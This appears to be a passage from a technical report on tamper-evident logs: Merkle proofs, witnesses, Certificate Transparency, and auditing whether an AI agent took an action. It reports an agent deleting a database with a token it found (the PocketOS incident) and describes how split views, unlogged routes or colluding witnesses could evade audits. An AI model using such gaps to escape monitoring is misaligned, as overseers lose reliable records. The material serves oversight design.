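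*Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) gives a general proof that a keeper has broken the hash function if they can produce two roots, a valid consistency proof and two lists of entries, where the first list isn't the beginning of the second. The proof holds even if the keeper invents the roots, whereas earlier results by Crosby assumed that each root came from a real list of entries, which a customer who sees only the root can't check.

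A consistency proof stays short as the log grows. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* puts the maximum at about two or three hashes per level of the tree, depending on which hashes the server stores. It also says that a reader's software should remember the size and root hash of the latest version of the log it has seen, and accept a newer tree head only with a valid consistency proof from that version.

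The consistency proof also saves work on proofs of absence. If the customer read all six entries at noon and found no deletion, she has to read only entries 7 and 8 in the evening. She can't learn their contents from the consistency proof alone, because it gives her only their combined hash. The proof also protects only entries that a tree head already covers. If the agent had deleted the database in the early afternoon, the company could have removed the entry recording it before the evening tree head, and the consistency proof would still be valid.

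### Two valid versions of one log

A consistency proof compares two tree heads that the same reader holds, so it can't reveal one she has never seen. Suppose the company keeps two logs of the agent's day. Log A has nine entries, including the deletion, and log B has only the other eight. The company shows A to its insurer and B to the customer. It signs both tree heads and extends both logs every day. Each reader receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs, and the customer also receives a valid proof that the deletion is absent. Showing different readers different versions of a log is called a split view, or equivocation.

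Consistency checks do make the deception harder to sustain. The customer's software accepts a new log only if it contains the old one, so the company can never merge the two versions. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that the server has to keep up the deception forever, and that it fails as soon as the server sends a reader the wrong version or the reader compares logs with someone else. If A and B are supposed to be the same log and the company can't supply a consistency proof between their tree heads, its own signatures are strong evidence that it issued two versions. Its only defence would be that someone had stolen its key or taken over its server.

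Someone has to make that comparison, so designers have proposed gossip protocols, in which readers share the tree heads they have seen. Dowling and colleagues list three ways to do this for web certificates. Browsers can return the log operator's promises to the websites that presented them, leave tree heads with websites for other visitors to pick up, or report directly to an auditor they trust. These reports can reveal which sites a person visits, so the protocols must also limit the harm to privacy.

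Readers have rarely gossiped in practice. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding of "next to no deployment in the wild" and attributes this to designs that need changes to the internet's infrastructure, communication among many participants, or a blockchain. A gossip protocol would also be little help to the agent's customer if she doesn't know who the company's other readers are.

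### Witnesses who countersign

Meiklejohn and colleagues replace gossip among readers with a small set of witnesses, independent parties that check and countersign a log's tree heads. When the log has grown, its server sends each witness the new tree head. The witness checks the server's signature and replies with the latest tree head it has stored. The server must then provide a consistency proof between the two. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new tree head and will sign it for any reader who asks. A reader accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

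The number of witness signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses could be dishonest. Suppose there are four witnesses, at most one of them is dishonest, and readers require three signatures. To get readers to accept both log A and log B, the company needs six signatures from four witnesses, so at least two witnesses must have signed both versions. At least one of those two is honest and would have refused to sign the second version, since the company can't prove it consistent with the first. In general, with 3F + 1 witnesses of which up to F are dishonest, readers need 2F + 1 signatures.

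Two colluding witnesses out of the four would defeat this. The company shows log A to one honest witness and log B to the other. Each honest witness sees a perfectly consistent log and signs it. The two colluders sign both, so each version has three signatures:

| Witness | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | signs | never sees it |
| Honest 2 | never sees it | signs |
| Colluder 1 | signs | signs |
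| Colluder 2 | signs | signs |

Readers could instead require a signature from every witness. A single honest witness would then prevent a split view, but any witness could block the log by going offline. The four-witness arrangement has a milder form of this problem, because if the dishonest witness refuses to sign, the other three must all be online whenever a reader wants an update. Meiklejohn and colleagues consider perfect uptime unrealistic, so their simulations assume fewer dishonest witnesses. In the simulation modelled on web certificates, with 99% uptime and one in eight witnesses dishonest, enough witnesses accepted a new tree head in about half a second. With 90% uptime and one in four dishonest, it took about three seconds because the server had to repeat its requests.

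Readers must also rely on the same witnesses. If the customer and the insurer trust separate groups of witnesses, the company can show each group a different log, even if nobody colludes with it.

Working witness networks now exist, but they are small. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes the ArmoredWitness, a small device with open-source hardware and software that volunteers can easily install. Custodians run 15 of them, all belonging to what transparency.dev calls one "reputational unit", the TrustFabric team, which operates the devices. Having 15 devices helps a lot against the risk that a faulty or stolen one might sign a false tree head, but they should probably count as one witness against the risk that TrustFabric itself might cooperate with a log's keeper.

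In 2025 and 2026, much of the work aimed to make it easier to connect logs with witnesses and make them compatible. Transparency.dev's outlook for 2025 listed common specifications for tree heads and for requesting a witness's signature, so that one witness can serve many kinds of log. Sigsum, an open-source system for publicly logging signatures, added named policies in February 2026 (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). A policy sets out which logs and witnesses a user's software trusts, and users can now refer to one by name instead of each writing their own. Sigsum's threat model assumes an attacker may control the log and "a few (not too many)" of the trusted witnesses, so the choice of witnesses is important.

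Witnesses also need to know which logs to watch. A Sigsum software release added support for fetching that information from a centrally managed list. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that updates its lists every 15 minutes, and explains how operators can get their logs added. The witness is a test system, and Geomys warns that it has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that no alarm will wake anyone if it fails.

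The agent's company could apply to have its log witnessed without revealing any customer's data, because a tree head in Meiklejohn and colleagues' design is only 112 bytes long and contains none of the entries. Witnesses therefore can't tell whether the entries are true, and would countersign a log full of false ones as long as entries were only ever added to it.

### Ten positions in a log of 10,000 events

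A keeper can also make a tree head hard to change by anchoring it, which means publishing the root where everyone can read it and the keeper can't alter it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested what anchoring adds to a log of an AI agent's actions. Its recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100. It hashes each tree's root together with the last hash it published, then publishes the new hash on a public blockchain.

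For the test, they generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions. Eight were spread through the log, and the other two were its last two events. At each position they tried an edit, a deletion, a reordering and a fork, which is a second version of the log that shares the same beginning. They then ran the verifier with different layers of protection switched on:

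| Change | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchored roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 9 of 10 found | all found | all found |
| Deletion | 9 of 10 found | all found | all found |
| Reordering | all found | all found | all found |
| Fork | none found | none found | all found |

A log with no chain revealed nothing, and no configuration raised a false alarm.

The plain chain missed an edit or deletion only at the last event, because no later event held its hash. The miss rate was one in ten because Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately made the last event one of their ten positions, so it doesn't show that a chain misses a tenth of all tampering. An intruder who picked an event at random would escape detection about once in 10,000 tries, but one who wanted to hide the latest event would escape every time.

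The Merkle trees detected this case because the 10,000 events filled groups of 100 exactly, so the recorder had already fixed the last event in a finished tree. An event in an unfinished group wouldn't have had that protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that detecting a cut-off ending after a break-in requires copies of the log on another machine, so the perfect score for deletions depends on what the verifier can still compare the log with.

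Neither the chain nor the trees detected forks, because each version was valid in itself. Forks were detected only by comparing them with roots already published from the original log. The tampering results come from a single run in which every outcome follows from the design, so they are better read as a check that the software works than as an estimate of how often it would catch a real attacker.

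Anchoring more often leaves less time to rewrite events, but it costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the fees from measurements on a test network and assumed current prices. For 100,000 events, anchoring every 100 events would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event a second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to alter events before an anchored root covers them. Anchoring every 1,000 events would cut the price on the cheaper network to 23 cents but lengthen the window to about 17 minutes. An operator could also gain time by delaying an anchor, and nobody would notice unless someone was watching for it.

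A public blockchain doesn't by itself rule out a split view, because readers must also know which account belongs to the company's recorder. If the company secretly used two accounts, it could anchor log A under one and log B under the other, and direct each reader to the matching account. The recorder's design therefore requires the operator to announce one official account, for example in a signed document, and only the first root anchored there for each group of events counts. As with witnesses, all readers have to look in the same place. If they can agree in advance on a witnessed log or a time-stamping service, that may be cheaper and simpler than using a blockchain.

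None of these methods can reveal an event that the software never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and Dowling and colleagues note that no theoretical measure can force a certificate authority to log a certificate.

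## What does Certificate Transparency prove about certificates left out of its logs?

Certificate Transparency (CT), the system of public logs for website certificates, gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log what they issue. Browsers that enforce CT reject any certificate that arrives without a log's signed promise to include it. An unlogged certificate is therefore of little use for impersonating a website, so finding no entry gives a site's owner some evidence that no usable certificate was issued.

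Owners need this protection because browsers accept certificates from hundreds of authorities, any of which could issue a site's certificate to the wrong person. Dowling and colleagues recall that in July 2011 an intruder obtained a valid certificate for google.com from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. Someone may have used it to intercept traffic for weeks before it was discovered on 28 August. In September 2015, with CT logs in operation, Google employees took at most three days to find unrequested certificates for two Google subdomains.

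### From the authority to the browser

Suppose a clinic asks an authority for a certificate for `clinic.example`. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, define what happens next:

1. The authority signs a precertificate, which contains the data of the planned certificate and a marker that makes browsers reject it. It sends this to one or more logs. The signature binds the authority, so wrongly issuing a precertificate counts as wrongly issuing the certificate.
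2. Each log checks that the precertificate leads back to an authority on its list, which keeps out spam. It immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signed promise to add the entry to its Merkle tree within a fixed period. This period is the maximum merge delay.
3. The authority puts the promises into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the clinic.
4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the signatures on the promises. If the certificate has no valid promise, the browser must reject it.

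The maximum delay is usually 24 hours (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, 2017). Educated Guesswork explains that the promise exists because of this delay. Authorities issue certificates within seconds, and a site whose certificate had just expired couldn't wait a day for an inclusion proof.

Browsers now require more than one promise. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and from three logs for one valid for longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Android has the same requirements, and Firefox's policy is based on Chrome's, according to a comment in its source code.

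### What the clinic can conclude

Suppose the clinic reads every entry in every log that Chrome recognises and finds only its own certificate. It can use the Merkle trees to verify that it has read every entry under the tree heads it holds, but not to find out whether an authority issued another certificate and never submitted it to a log.

The browser's refusal supplies the missing step:

```
browser accepts a certificate → the certificate carries valid promises
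logs keep their promises      → the certificate is in a log after the delay
```

If a certificate is still in none of the logs after the delay, either a log operator failed to add it as promised or the browser would reject it. So if the operators are honest, the clinic can conclude that a browser that enforces CT would accept no other certificate for its site, though an authority may still have issued one.

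Unlogged certificates exist. DigiCert, a certificate authority, says some customers used to ask it to keep their certificates out of the logs to hide the domain names. These certificates still worked, but browsers showed a warning. A certificate that fails Google Chrome's CT policy fails to validate, but Chrome doesn't count issuing it as a violation by the authority.

Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities that Chrome trusts to log every precertificate in at least one recognised log before they issue the certificate. DigiCert announced that it would log all newly issued public certificates from 1 June. A missing entry is now better evidence that no authority trusted by Chrome issued a certificate, but only to the extent that authorities obey the rule. Chrome can limit or remove its trust in an authority that breaks it,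 but somebody has to discover the violation first.

The rule also has a gap if read literally, because it requires authorities to log precertificates but only recommends that they log final certificates. An authority that skipped the precertificate might therefore issue an unlogged certificate without breaking this requirement. Browsers that enforce CT would still reject the certificate.

### Where an unlogged certificate can still work

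During the merge delay, a browser may accept a certificate that nobody can yet find in a log. If the log signs a promise at 14:00 on Monday to add a certificate within 24 hours, an impersonator could use that certificate until 14:00 on Tuesday before it had to appear. A search at noon on Tuesday can therefore miss certificates promised after noon on Monday.

A newer log format greatly shortens this window. Chrome accepts logs that use static-ct-api, a specification for publishing a log as ordinary files, and *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* sets their maximum delay at one minute. The clinic still has to check the log, recognise the false certificate and get the certificate authority to revoke it.

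The conclusion also fails for software that doesn't enforce CT, and even Chrome has exceptions:

- It enforces CT only for certificates from authorities in its default list, as DeBlasio (2026), in *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, notes. A company that installs its own authority on its computers can issue unlogged certificates that work there.
- An administrator can set policies that exempt certain certificates.
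- Chrome stops enforcing CT if its newest list of recognised logs is 70 days old. This lets new logs come into use without breaking old copies of Chrome, but a browser that has gone ten weeks without updates has lost the protection.

Some applications that use old, frozen lists of logs appear to check for promises but gain no protection from doing so. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* describes two imitation logs that keep these applications working. Anyone can download the imitation logs' private keys and sign the promises these applications expect, so a certificate can pass the check without appearing in any real log.

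An attacker who plans to use a certificate only against software that doesn't really enforce Certificate Transparency has no reason to log it. For such a certificate, m in Bayes' rule (the chance of finding no entry if the event happened) may be close to 100%. For a certificate that an up-to-date Chrome accepts, m is small.

### How a broken promise becomes evidence

The browser checks only that a log operator signed a promise to publish the certificate. If two log operators colluded, they could sign promises for a false certificate and never publish it, as Hardenize's *Chrome removes One Google Log requirement from CT policy* points out. Submitting test certificates wouldn't expose them, because they could publish those and hide only the false one.

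Someone who received the false certificate can catch such a log if they save its signed promise. After the delay has passed, they obtain a later tree head and ask for an inclusion proof. Laurie and colleagues count failure to supply one as evidence of misbehaviour, and the signature shows that the log made the promise.

A log may fail to respond only because of a network fault. A monitor, a service that downloads every entry and rebuilds the root hash, provides stronger evidence. If its complete copy matches the later tree head and lacks the certificate, the log has broken its promise to include it. This proof of absence is again the size of the whole log, but many people can use the same copy.

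Dowling and colleagues prove that a malicious monitor can't make an honest log appear to have broken a signed promise without forging a signature or breaking the hash function.

*Maximum Merge Delay*, a mailing-list post, notes that the 2013 specification is inconsistent about what a log must do to keep its promise. The log must at least sign a tree head that covers the certificate before the deadline, but the specification doesn't clearly require it to publish that tree head by then. If publication isn't required by the deadline, a log could meet it while outsiders still couldn't find the entry.

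People have also disagreed about whether an accuser needs the signed promise. *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* argues that a signed tree head is enough if it covers entries whose timestamps show that the log added them late. The specification treats each timestamped entry as corresponding to a promise, so the log's signature on the tree also covers those timestamps.

Logs sometimes miss deadlines without fraud. Google (2016) reported that its Aviator log exceeded its maximum delay on 16 October 2016. The delay had grown from about 1.5 hours to 26.2 hours over three days, because submitters had sent an unusually large number of certificates over the preceding day and Aviator couldn't add them quickly enough. A clinic that searched Aviator just after the normal deadline could have missed a certificate that browsers already accepted.

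A crash could cause a more lasting failure. *CT server benchmarks* (Pierre, 2025) compared the speed of several log programs. Andrew Ayer, founder of the monitoring company SSLMate, then tested one of them, CompactLog, and found that it returned promises without first forcing the data onto disk. If the machine lost power before the data reached the disk, the authority might hold a valid promise for an entry that the log had lost.

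### Accusing a log without naming the site

If a log leaves out a certificate that it promised to include, a browser normally has to reveal the certificate to report the omission, which also reveals a site that its user visited. Eskandarian and colleagues designed a way to prove the omission to a browser vendor such as Google without revealing the certificate.

The method relies on the time in the promise. Suppose the browser holds promise y, and the log has two neighbouring entries, x and z:

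```
entry x      position 5,001    time 14:02:07
promise y                      time 14:02:08
entry z      position 5,002    time 14:02:09
```

If the log keeps entries in strict time order, these two neighbours prove that y is missing, just as entries 4 and 5 could prove that the agent's log had no entry from 14:05.

Showing x and z openly would endanger the user's privacy even if y stayed hidden. Google could visit a site it suspected the user of visiting and check whether that site's promise fell between the two times. The browser therefore hides all three items in commitments, such as the Pedersen commitments used in zero-knowledge sets. Multiplying two of these gives a commitment to the sum of their contents:

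```
(g^a × h^r) × (g^b × h^s) = g^(a+b) × h^(r+s)
```

Google can therefore add hidden numbers without learning them. Write I for an entry's position, T for its time and H for its hash. The proof has four steps:

1. The browser sends commitments to the positions, times and hashes, and to the log's signatures on them.
2. Google combines the commitments to get T + H for all three items and I + H for x and z. The browser proves in zero knowledge that the log signed these sums, as well as the hashes of x and z. Since both of an entry's sums contain its hash, the browser can't attach one entry's time to another's position.
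3. The browser proves that I for x, plus 1, equals I for z, so the entries are neighbours.
4. It proves that T for y minus T for x, and T for z minus T for y, are both greater than zero.

This is safe only if it is infeasible to find two inputs whose hashes are close together, a slightly stronger requirement than the usual one, which covers only identical hashes. Otherwise, a cheat might disguise a small difference between hashes as a difference in position.

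Eskandarian and colleagues used a partial prototype on an ordinary laptop to estimate the size of a proof and the time needed to make and check it. A proof would take 333,216 bytes, about 5.0 seconds to make and 2.3 seconds to check, though their introduction gives the checking time as about three seconds. Seven signature proofs account for 95% of the size, and the researchers estimated the figures for these by measuring one signature check and multiplying by seven. The proof's size and the time it takes don't grow with the log, and a browser would need the proof only after finding a broken promise.

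The logs would have to change more than the browsers. Each certificate would need four extra signatures, one with the promise and three with the entry. Every promise would need a unique timestamp, and entries would have to follow the order of those timestamps. CT provided none of this, and its logs could add waiting entries in any order. A log's operator could try to block the proof by placing dummy entries on either side of the gap and refusing to show them, but monitors would notice when they downloaded the whole log.

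The method also can't always keep the site private. If a log omitted only one certificate and that certificate belonged to a public site, Google could identify it by checking every public promise against the log, so the method is mainly useful for sites that the public can't reach. It also gives investigators little information, because they learn that the log omitted a certificate but not which one. In a variant, the browser reveals the hash of the missing promise, so that other browsers can reject the certificate without Google learning the site's name.

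### What browsers check today

Chrome's auditing follows a simpler design, described in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020). Stark and Thompson wrote that Chrome verified the signature on each log's promise to include a certificate but didn't check that the log had included it. Their design adds this check for users who opt in.

Chrome also monitors the logs directly with a program called Monologue, which tests whether they are available, include certificates and remain consistent (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Security engineers take turns handling problems and aim to respond within 24 hours. Some incidents come from auditing the logs' promises.

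The clinic must therefore rely on Google to investigate reports and act on them, whereas anyone could check a proof like the one Eskandarian and colleagues designed. Auditing also covers only users who opt in, so if an attacker shows a false certificate to a single person who hasn't, and the logs hide it, that person's browser won't report the broken promise.

### Entries that a search doesn't find

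Even if every log works as it should, the clinic still has to find the entry. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) calculated that the smallest set of logs that would cover Chrome's policy grew by about 28 GB a day in the second half of 2018. Few site owners could download and process that much, so most would use a monitor's search service.

Li and colleagues tested five such services. They searched for the 1,000 most popular websites in October 2018 and for 5,000 less popular ones in January 2019. Nobody has a complete list of the certificates for these sites, so they compared each service with the combined results of all five:

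| Service | Certificates missed, top 1,000 sites | Certificates missed, sites ranked 500,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.9% |
| Google | 52.3% | 6.7% |

The figures could be too low because they don't include certificates that all five services missed. They are also higher than the share of owners who would get an incomplete answer. SSLMate missed almost half of the certificates for the top sites, but its results were incomplete for only 164 of the 982 sites that had any certificates, because a few sites have enormous numbers of them.

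Li and colleagues traced some of the gaps to particular faults. Crt.sh had left some records unprocessed for over a year. Censys had lost records from certain days and told the researchers that a data migration might have caused the loss. Google's service often failed to return certificates that the logs held only as precertificates, and these made up about 77% of its missing results for the top sites. An attacker who knew of such a fault could try to log a false certificate in the form that the clinic's service tends to miss. The average miss rate would then be a poor estimate of m.

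SSLMate disputes its results. In *Reliability of Monitors*, Kimura (2023) asked a mailing list about a later version of the study. Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results. He also said they had counted certificates that browsers wouldn't accept, and precertificates that SSLMate left out because it returned the matching final certificate. According to Ayer, they couldn't name one certificate that met browsers' CT rules and was missing from his service.

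Ayer has a commercial interest in the answer, but his objections are specific, and the 47.1% figure is a doubtful measure of SSLMate's reliability. His objections don't account for the other services' faults. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues obtained 102 certificates for domains they controlled, so they knew which certificates each service should return. Four services, including SSLMate, returned every certificate within eight hours, while Facebook's service still lacked 21 about four weeks after the authority issued them.

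Some of the same researchers later built a tool that compares monitors automatically. In a 52-day trial covering about 6,000 domains, it found 14 potential faults in the design or software of six monitors.

The change of log format has created another way to miss an entry. Laurie and colleagues published a second version of CT in 2021, which officially replaced the 2013 specification. But under the log policy in its *Certificate Transparency*, Google Chrome still tests logs against either the 2013 specification or the newer static-ct-api. The static-ct-api format is still developing, and Ayer (2026) announced its latest version in March in *static-ct-api v1.1.0*.

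When Chrome first accepted static logs, it still required each certificate to have a promise from at least one log of the older kind. This gave monitor operators time to add support for the new format. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the requirement in November 2025, after the operators of many major monitors had reported that they were ready. Chrome's current policy does not include the requirement, so a certificate can now satisfy Chrome while appearing only in static logs.

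A monitor that can't read static logs will miss certificates logged only there, even though Chrome will accept them. *Static Certificate Transparency*, from the certificate search service MerkleMap, criticises the format because clients can't request a proof by an entry's hash and must download several files to read a range of entries. It describes support for the format as a possible future addition to MerkleMap. Until a service reads static logs, the clinic can't use an empty search result from it to rule out certificates logged only in them.

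## What must hold before absence from a log shows that the event did not happen?

Certificate Transparency works because browsers refuse certificates that come without a log operator's promise to record them. But a database server usually carries out a deletion whether or not anyone has logged it. The customer therefore can't conclude from a log without a `delete_database` entry that the agent deleted nothing, unless she has some other reason to think a deletion would have been logged.

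### Two histories with the same records

Zhao uses a simple model to prove when an auditor can't have such a reason. In this model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may leave actions out but never invents any. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records.

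The auditor judges a claim such as "every action in this period met the policy" to be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". A rule for choosing the answer is sound if it never yields "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Suppose the claim is true in a given history, but the agent could have taken one more action that breached the policy, that its team left out of the log, and that no independent writer saw. Adding that action would make the claim false without changing the records, so the auditor couldn't tell the two histories apart. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" for both. If such an action could be added to every possible history, a sound rule could never return "supported".

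For example, an agent with eight logged calls may have made a ninth that was not logged. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints over the eight entries don't help determine whether the ninth call happened.

If an event could have happened by even one route that a log doesn't cover, its absence from the log doesn't show that it did not happen. Suppose a gateway records every email that leaves a firm, but an agent can also upload files to a website. The gateway's log might support a claim that the agent emailed no documents outside the firm, but it can't support a claim that the agent sent none out by any route.

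Assuming that the audited party never invents actions doesn't weaken the result, because allowing invented entries would only give the auditor more histories to rule out.

### A month of emails

Zhao uses the invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm says that "a person approves every external email", but doesn't specify a period, a policy or any records. Zhao rewrites this as a claim that an auditor can test: in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm met version 3 of a particular policy. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sends the email. The auditor has the agent's log, an authorization server's log of approvals, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

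For one email on 4 March, the authorization server recorded an approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs. This email met the policy, but the auditor still has to check the others.

On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat interface, and the authorization server's log, which is complete for that period, has no matching approval. This email alone makes the claim about March false, whatever happened to the rest.

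Refuting such a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Without that exception, the auditor would have to match every March delivery to an approval to support the claim, and would also need to know that the gateway's log was complete for the month and that no external email could bypass the gateway.

Even this refutation depends on a complete log, because the violation is a missing approval. A claim that the agent never called `delete_database` is easier to refute, because one genuine entry for such a call is enough, even if half the log is missing.

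Zhao treats the gateway and the authorization server as independent because other teams run them. That may satisfy the firm's own auditor, but an outside customer who distrusts the whole firm has reason to treat all three logs as the firm's own records. If she does, she can't consider the claim supported.

### What a complete range of records proves

He and Yu prove a positive result for their telemetry system, in which software on each machine numbers, signs and chains its records. A search covers a complete range of records if it meets five conditions:

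1. Every batch of records for the period has a valid signature.
2. Each batch contains the correct hash of the batch before it.
3. The record numbers have no gaps.
4. The verifier has the exact definition of the record format.
5. The highest record number matches a checkpoint that the collector has sent to separate storage or to a witness.

If all five conditions hold and an exact search of the whole range finds nothing, then no matching event was "observed and accepted by trusted instrumentation" in that period. This follows because the conditions ensure that the verifier has every accepted record, and the search examined all of them.

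The theorem requires trustworthy recording software, a trustworthy collector, an honest checkpoint signer, and an honest program for verifying a range. Someone must also control who may publish record formats and which software may use them. The guarantee doesn't cover compromised machines or stolen keys.

He and Yu's result is compatible with Zhao's because He and Yu assume that the recording software is honest, whereas Zhao allows the audited party to leave things out. A customer who doesn't trust the company's recording software is in the situation Zhao describes.

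The theorem uses the times written in the records, and clocks on different machines may disagree. If a clock may be off by up to two seconds, a customer who asks about 14:00 to 15:00 has to search from 13:59:58 to 15:00:02. She may also have to wait until a checkpoint covers the end of the wider period.

In tests by He and Yu, the system answered 60 questions about healthy services while a neighbouring service was failing, and each time it correctly certified that no fault had occurred. They then dropped network traffic in 30 trials. The verifier reported a gap in 28 and a cut-off ending in two, and never wrongly called the range complete. These are the developers' tests of their own system, and dropping traffic tests what happens when the system loses records it has already made, not when the software never observes an event.

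For the customer, an empty search result rules out a deletion only if all of these statements are true:

```
a deletion happened            → it passed a recording point
it passed a recording point    → an entry for it was written
an entry was written           → it is in the committed log
it is in the committed log     → the search finds it
```

Cryptography can establish the last two steps, given the right tree head and search condition. Evidence for the first two must come from how the system is built or from other records. That evidence can be useful without being certain. If 2% of deletions would avoid every recording point and the software would fail to record 1% of the rest, the log would miss about 3% of deletions. If the probability that a deletion happened was 10% before the search, finding no entry would reduce it to about 0.3%, provided the last two steps always hold.

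### A gate that every action must pass

One way to secure the first step is to put a gate between the agent and everything it can act on. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a design for controlling coding agents, intercepts each system call before the kernel carries it out, so a call that it denies has no effect. A proxy handles network requests similarly. Such a gate can catch actions hidden inside a tool, such as a database deletion inside a test suite.

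A missing entry is evidence that an action did not happen only if the gate writes each entry to disk before it lets the action through. If the gate acts first and crashes before writing, a deletion can leave no entry. Writing first can cause a false alarm, since a crash before the action may leave an entry for a deletion that never happened, but it can't conceal a deletion. Waiting for the disk write slows the agent down.

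*Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate in the operating system's kernel for tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. The agent can't access the gate's memory, and it can reach the machine's services only through the gate. After each decision, the gate takes 0.73 microseconds to record the time, agent, tool, verdict and a hash of the arguments, and to link the record to the previous one.

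Two details limit what a missing record would show. The gate keeps its records in a ring buffer, where new records normally overwrite the oldest, so an old deletion may leave no trace unless another program copies the records out in time. The record also contains only a hash of the arguments, so a customer who searches the shell commands for a deletion can't read what the agent ran.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a gateway that records tool calls without blocking any. It can run separately from the agent and require all calls within a "declared scope" to pass through it. A call's absence from the log can therefore support a claim that the call did not happen, but only if the call would have been within that scope.

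A gate on one machine also can't record requests sent from other machines with the same credential. In the PocketOS incident, the agent found a token that let it delete data through Railway's interface. A gate on the agent's machine might have recorded the request, but anyone with a copy of the token could have sent the same request from another computer. To prevent this, PocketOS would have had to ensure that only the gate held credentials that could delete the data. No legitimate request could then have got through while the gate was down.

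### A record kept by the other side

The service that receives an agent's request can keep its own record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service signs a receipt for each call. Here the agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for, who may use another company to run it. The protocol works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorization token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature prevents anyone from replacing that key.
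2. The service checks the token and either performs the request or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and sends it to a public log that independent witnesses countersign.
5. The owner looks up the receipts for the token, checks their signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts them.

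Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt, because they don't have the service's signing key. The owner still has to trust the service to issue a receipt for every call. A service working with the company can withhold a receipt or sign a false one. Figuera assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest, but this assumption helps with a particular deletion only if the honest service saw it.

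The cryptography takes little processor time. On a laptop with a simulated log, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took about 0.28 milliseconds. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes. These times don't include sending the receipt to a real public log. Figuera suggests that services send receipts in the background to avoid delaying the agent, but a crash could then destroy the receipt for an action that had already happened, unless the service had saved the receipt first.

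An owner who finds no receipt faces the same problem as a customer who finds no log entry. An agent that does something without calling a participating service produces no receipt. The log might also return ten matching receipts with valid proofs and withhold another ten. To rule out withholding, Figuera suggests that the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, that the owner download and search the whole log, or that services send each receipt to several logs.

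The owner also has to search for the right token. If Railway had used this system, a search for the token that PocketOS meant its agent to use would have missed a deletion made with another token. The more immediate obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

Ordinary records kept by a database or email provider can serve the same purpose without the new protocol, if the auditor trusts the provider and can obtain the records. The auditor should check both the provider's records and the agent's log for entries missing from the other, as in a financial audit. If an action appears only in the agent's log, the agent may have invented it, or the action may have failed before reaching the provider.

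*DFAH-Bench* (2026) reports a small test of this kind of comparison. The experimenters ran agents 48 times on artificial accounting tasks, deleted tool calls from the recorded paths, and compared the damaged records with another record made where the tools completed their work. The comparison detected every deletion, with no false alarms. But the software that produced the two records shared a process and the tools' code, so a fault in that code could have removed the same call from both.

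### Attested hardware

Attestation lets a customer check what software a machine is running. When the machine starts, a chip computes hashes of the software the machine loads and signs them with a key that the manufacturer certifies. The customer compares these hashes with those of software that she, or an expert she trusts, has inspected. If they match, and the inspected software writes an entry before every tool call, she no longer has to trust the company's claim that its software records every call.

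Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a user's own device. Apple records the hashes of the servers' software in a public log that it can only add to. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers that attest to running this software can read it. Apple says that the servers don't keep the user's data after answering, and outside researchers can inspect the software to test that claim. The user can therefore rely on evidence of what the software can do, rather than on the absence of a "data saved" entry from a log.

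Attestation replaces trust in the company's recording software with trust in the system that attests to it and in the inspection of its code. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) note in *PeerReview* that attestation needs special hardware, a trusted operating system kernel, and a way to certify both hardware and software. If someone extracts the chip's key, they can sign hashes of software that isn't running. The inspection can miss a bug, and a program that fails to record some events will still produce a valid attestation. Someone must also inspect every new release.

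The attestation covers only the machine that produces it. If the company runs a second agent with the same database password on an ordinary server, that agent can delete the database without leaving an entry in the attested log. Apple's design deals with a similar problem by encrypting the user's request so that an ordinary server can't read it. The agent's company could likewise release the database password only to machines with a valid attestation.

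### Replaying the agent's software

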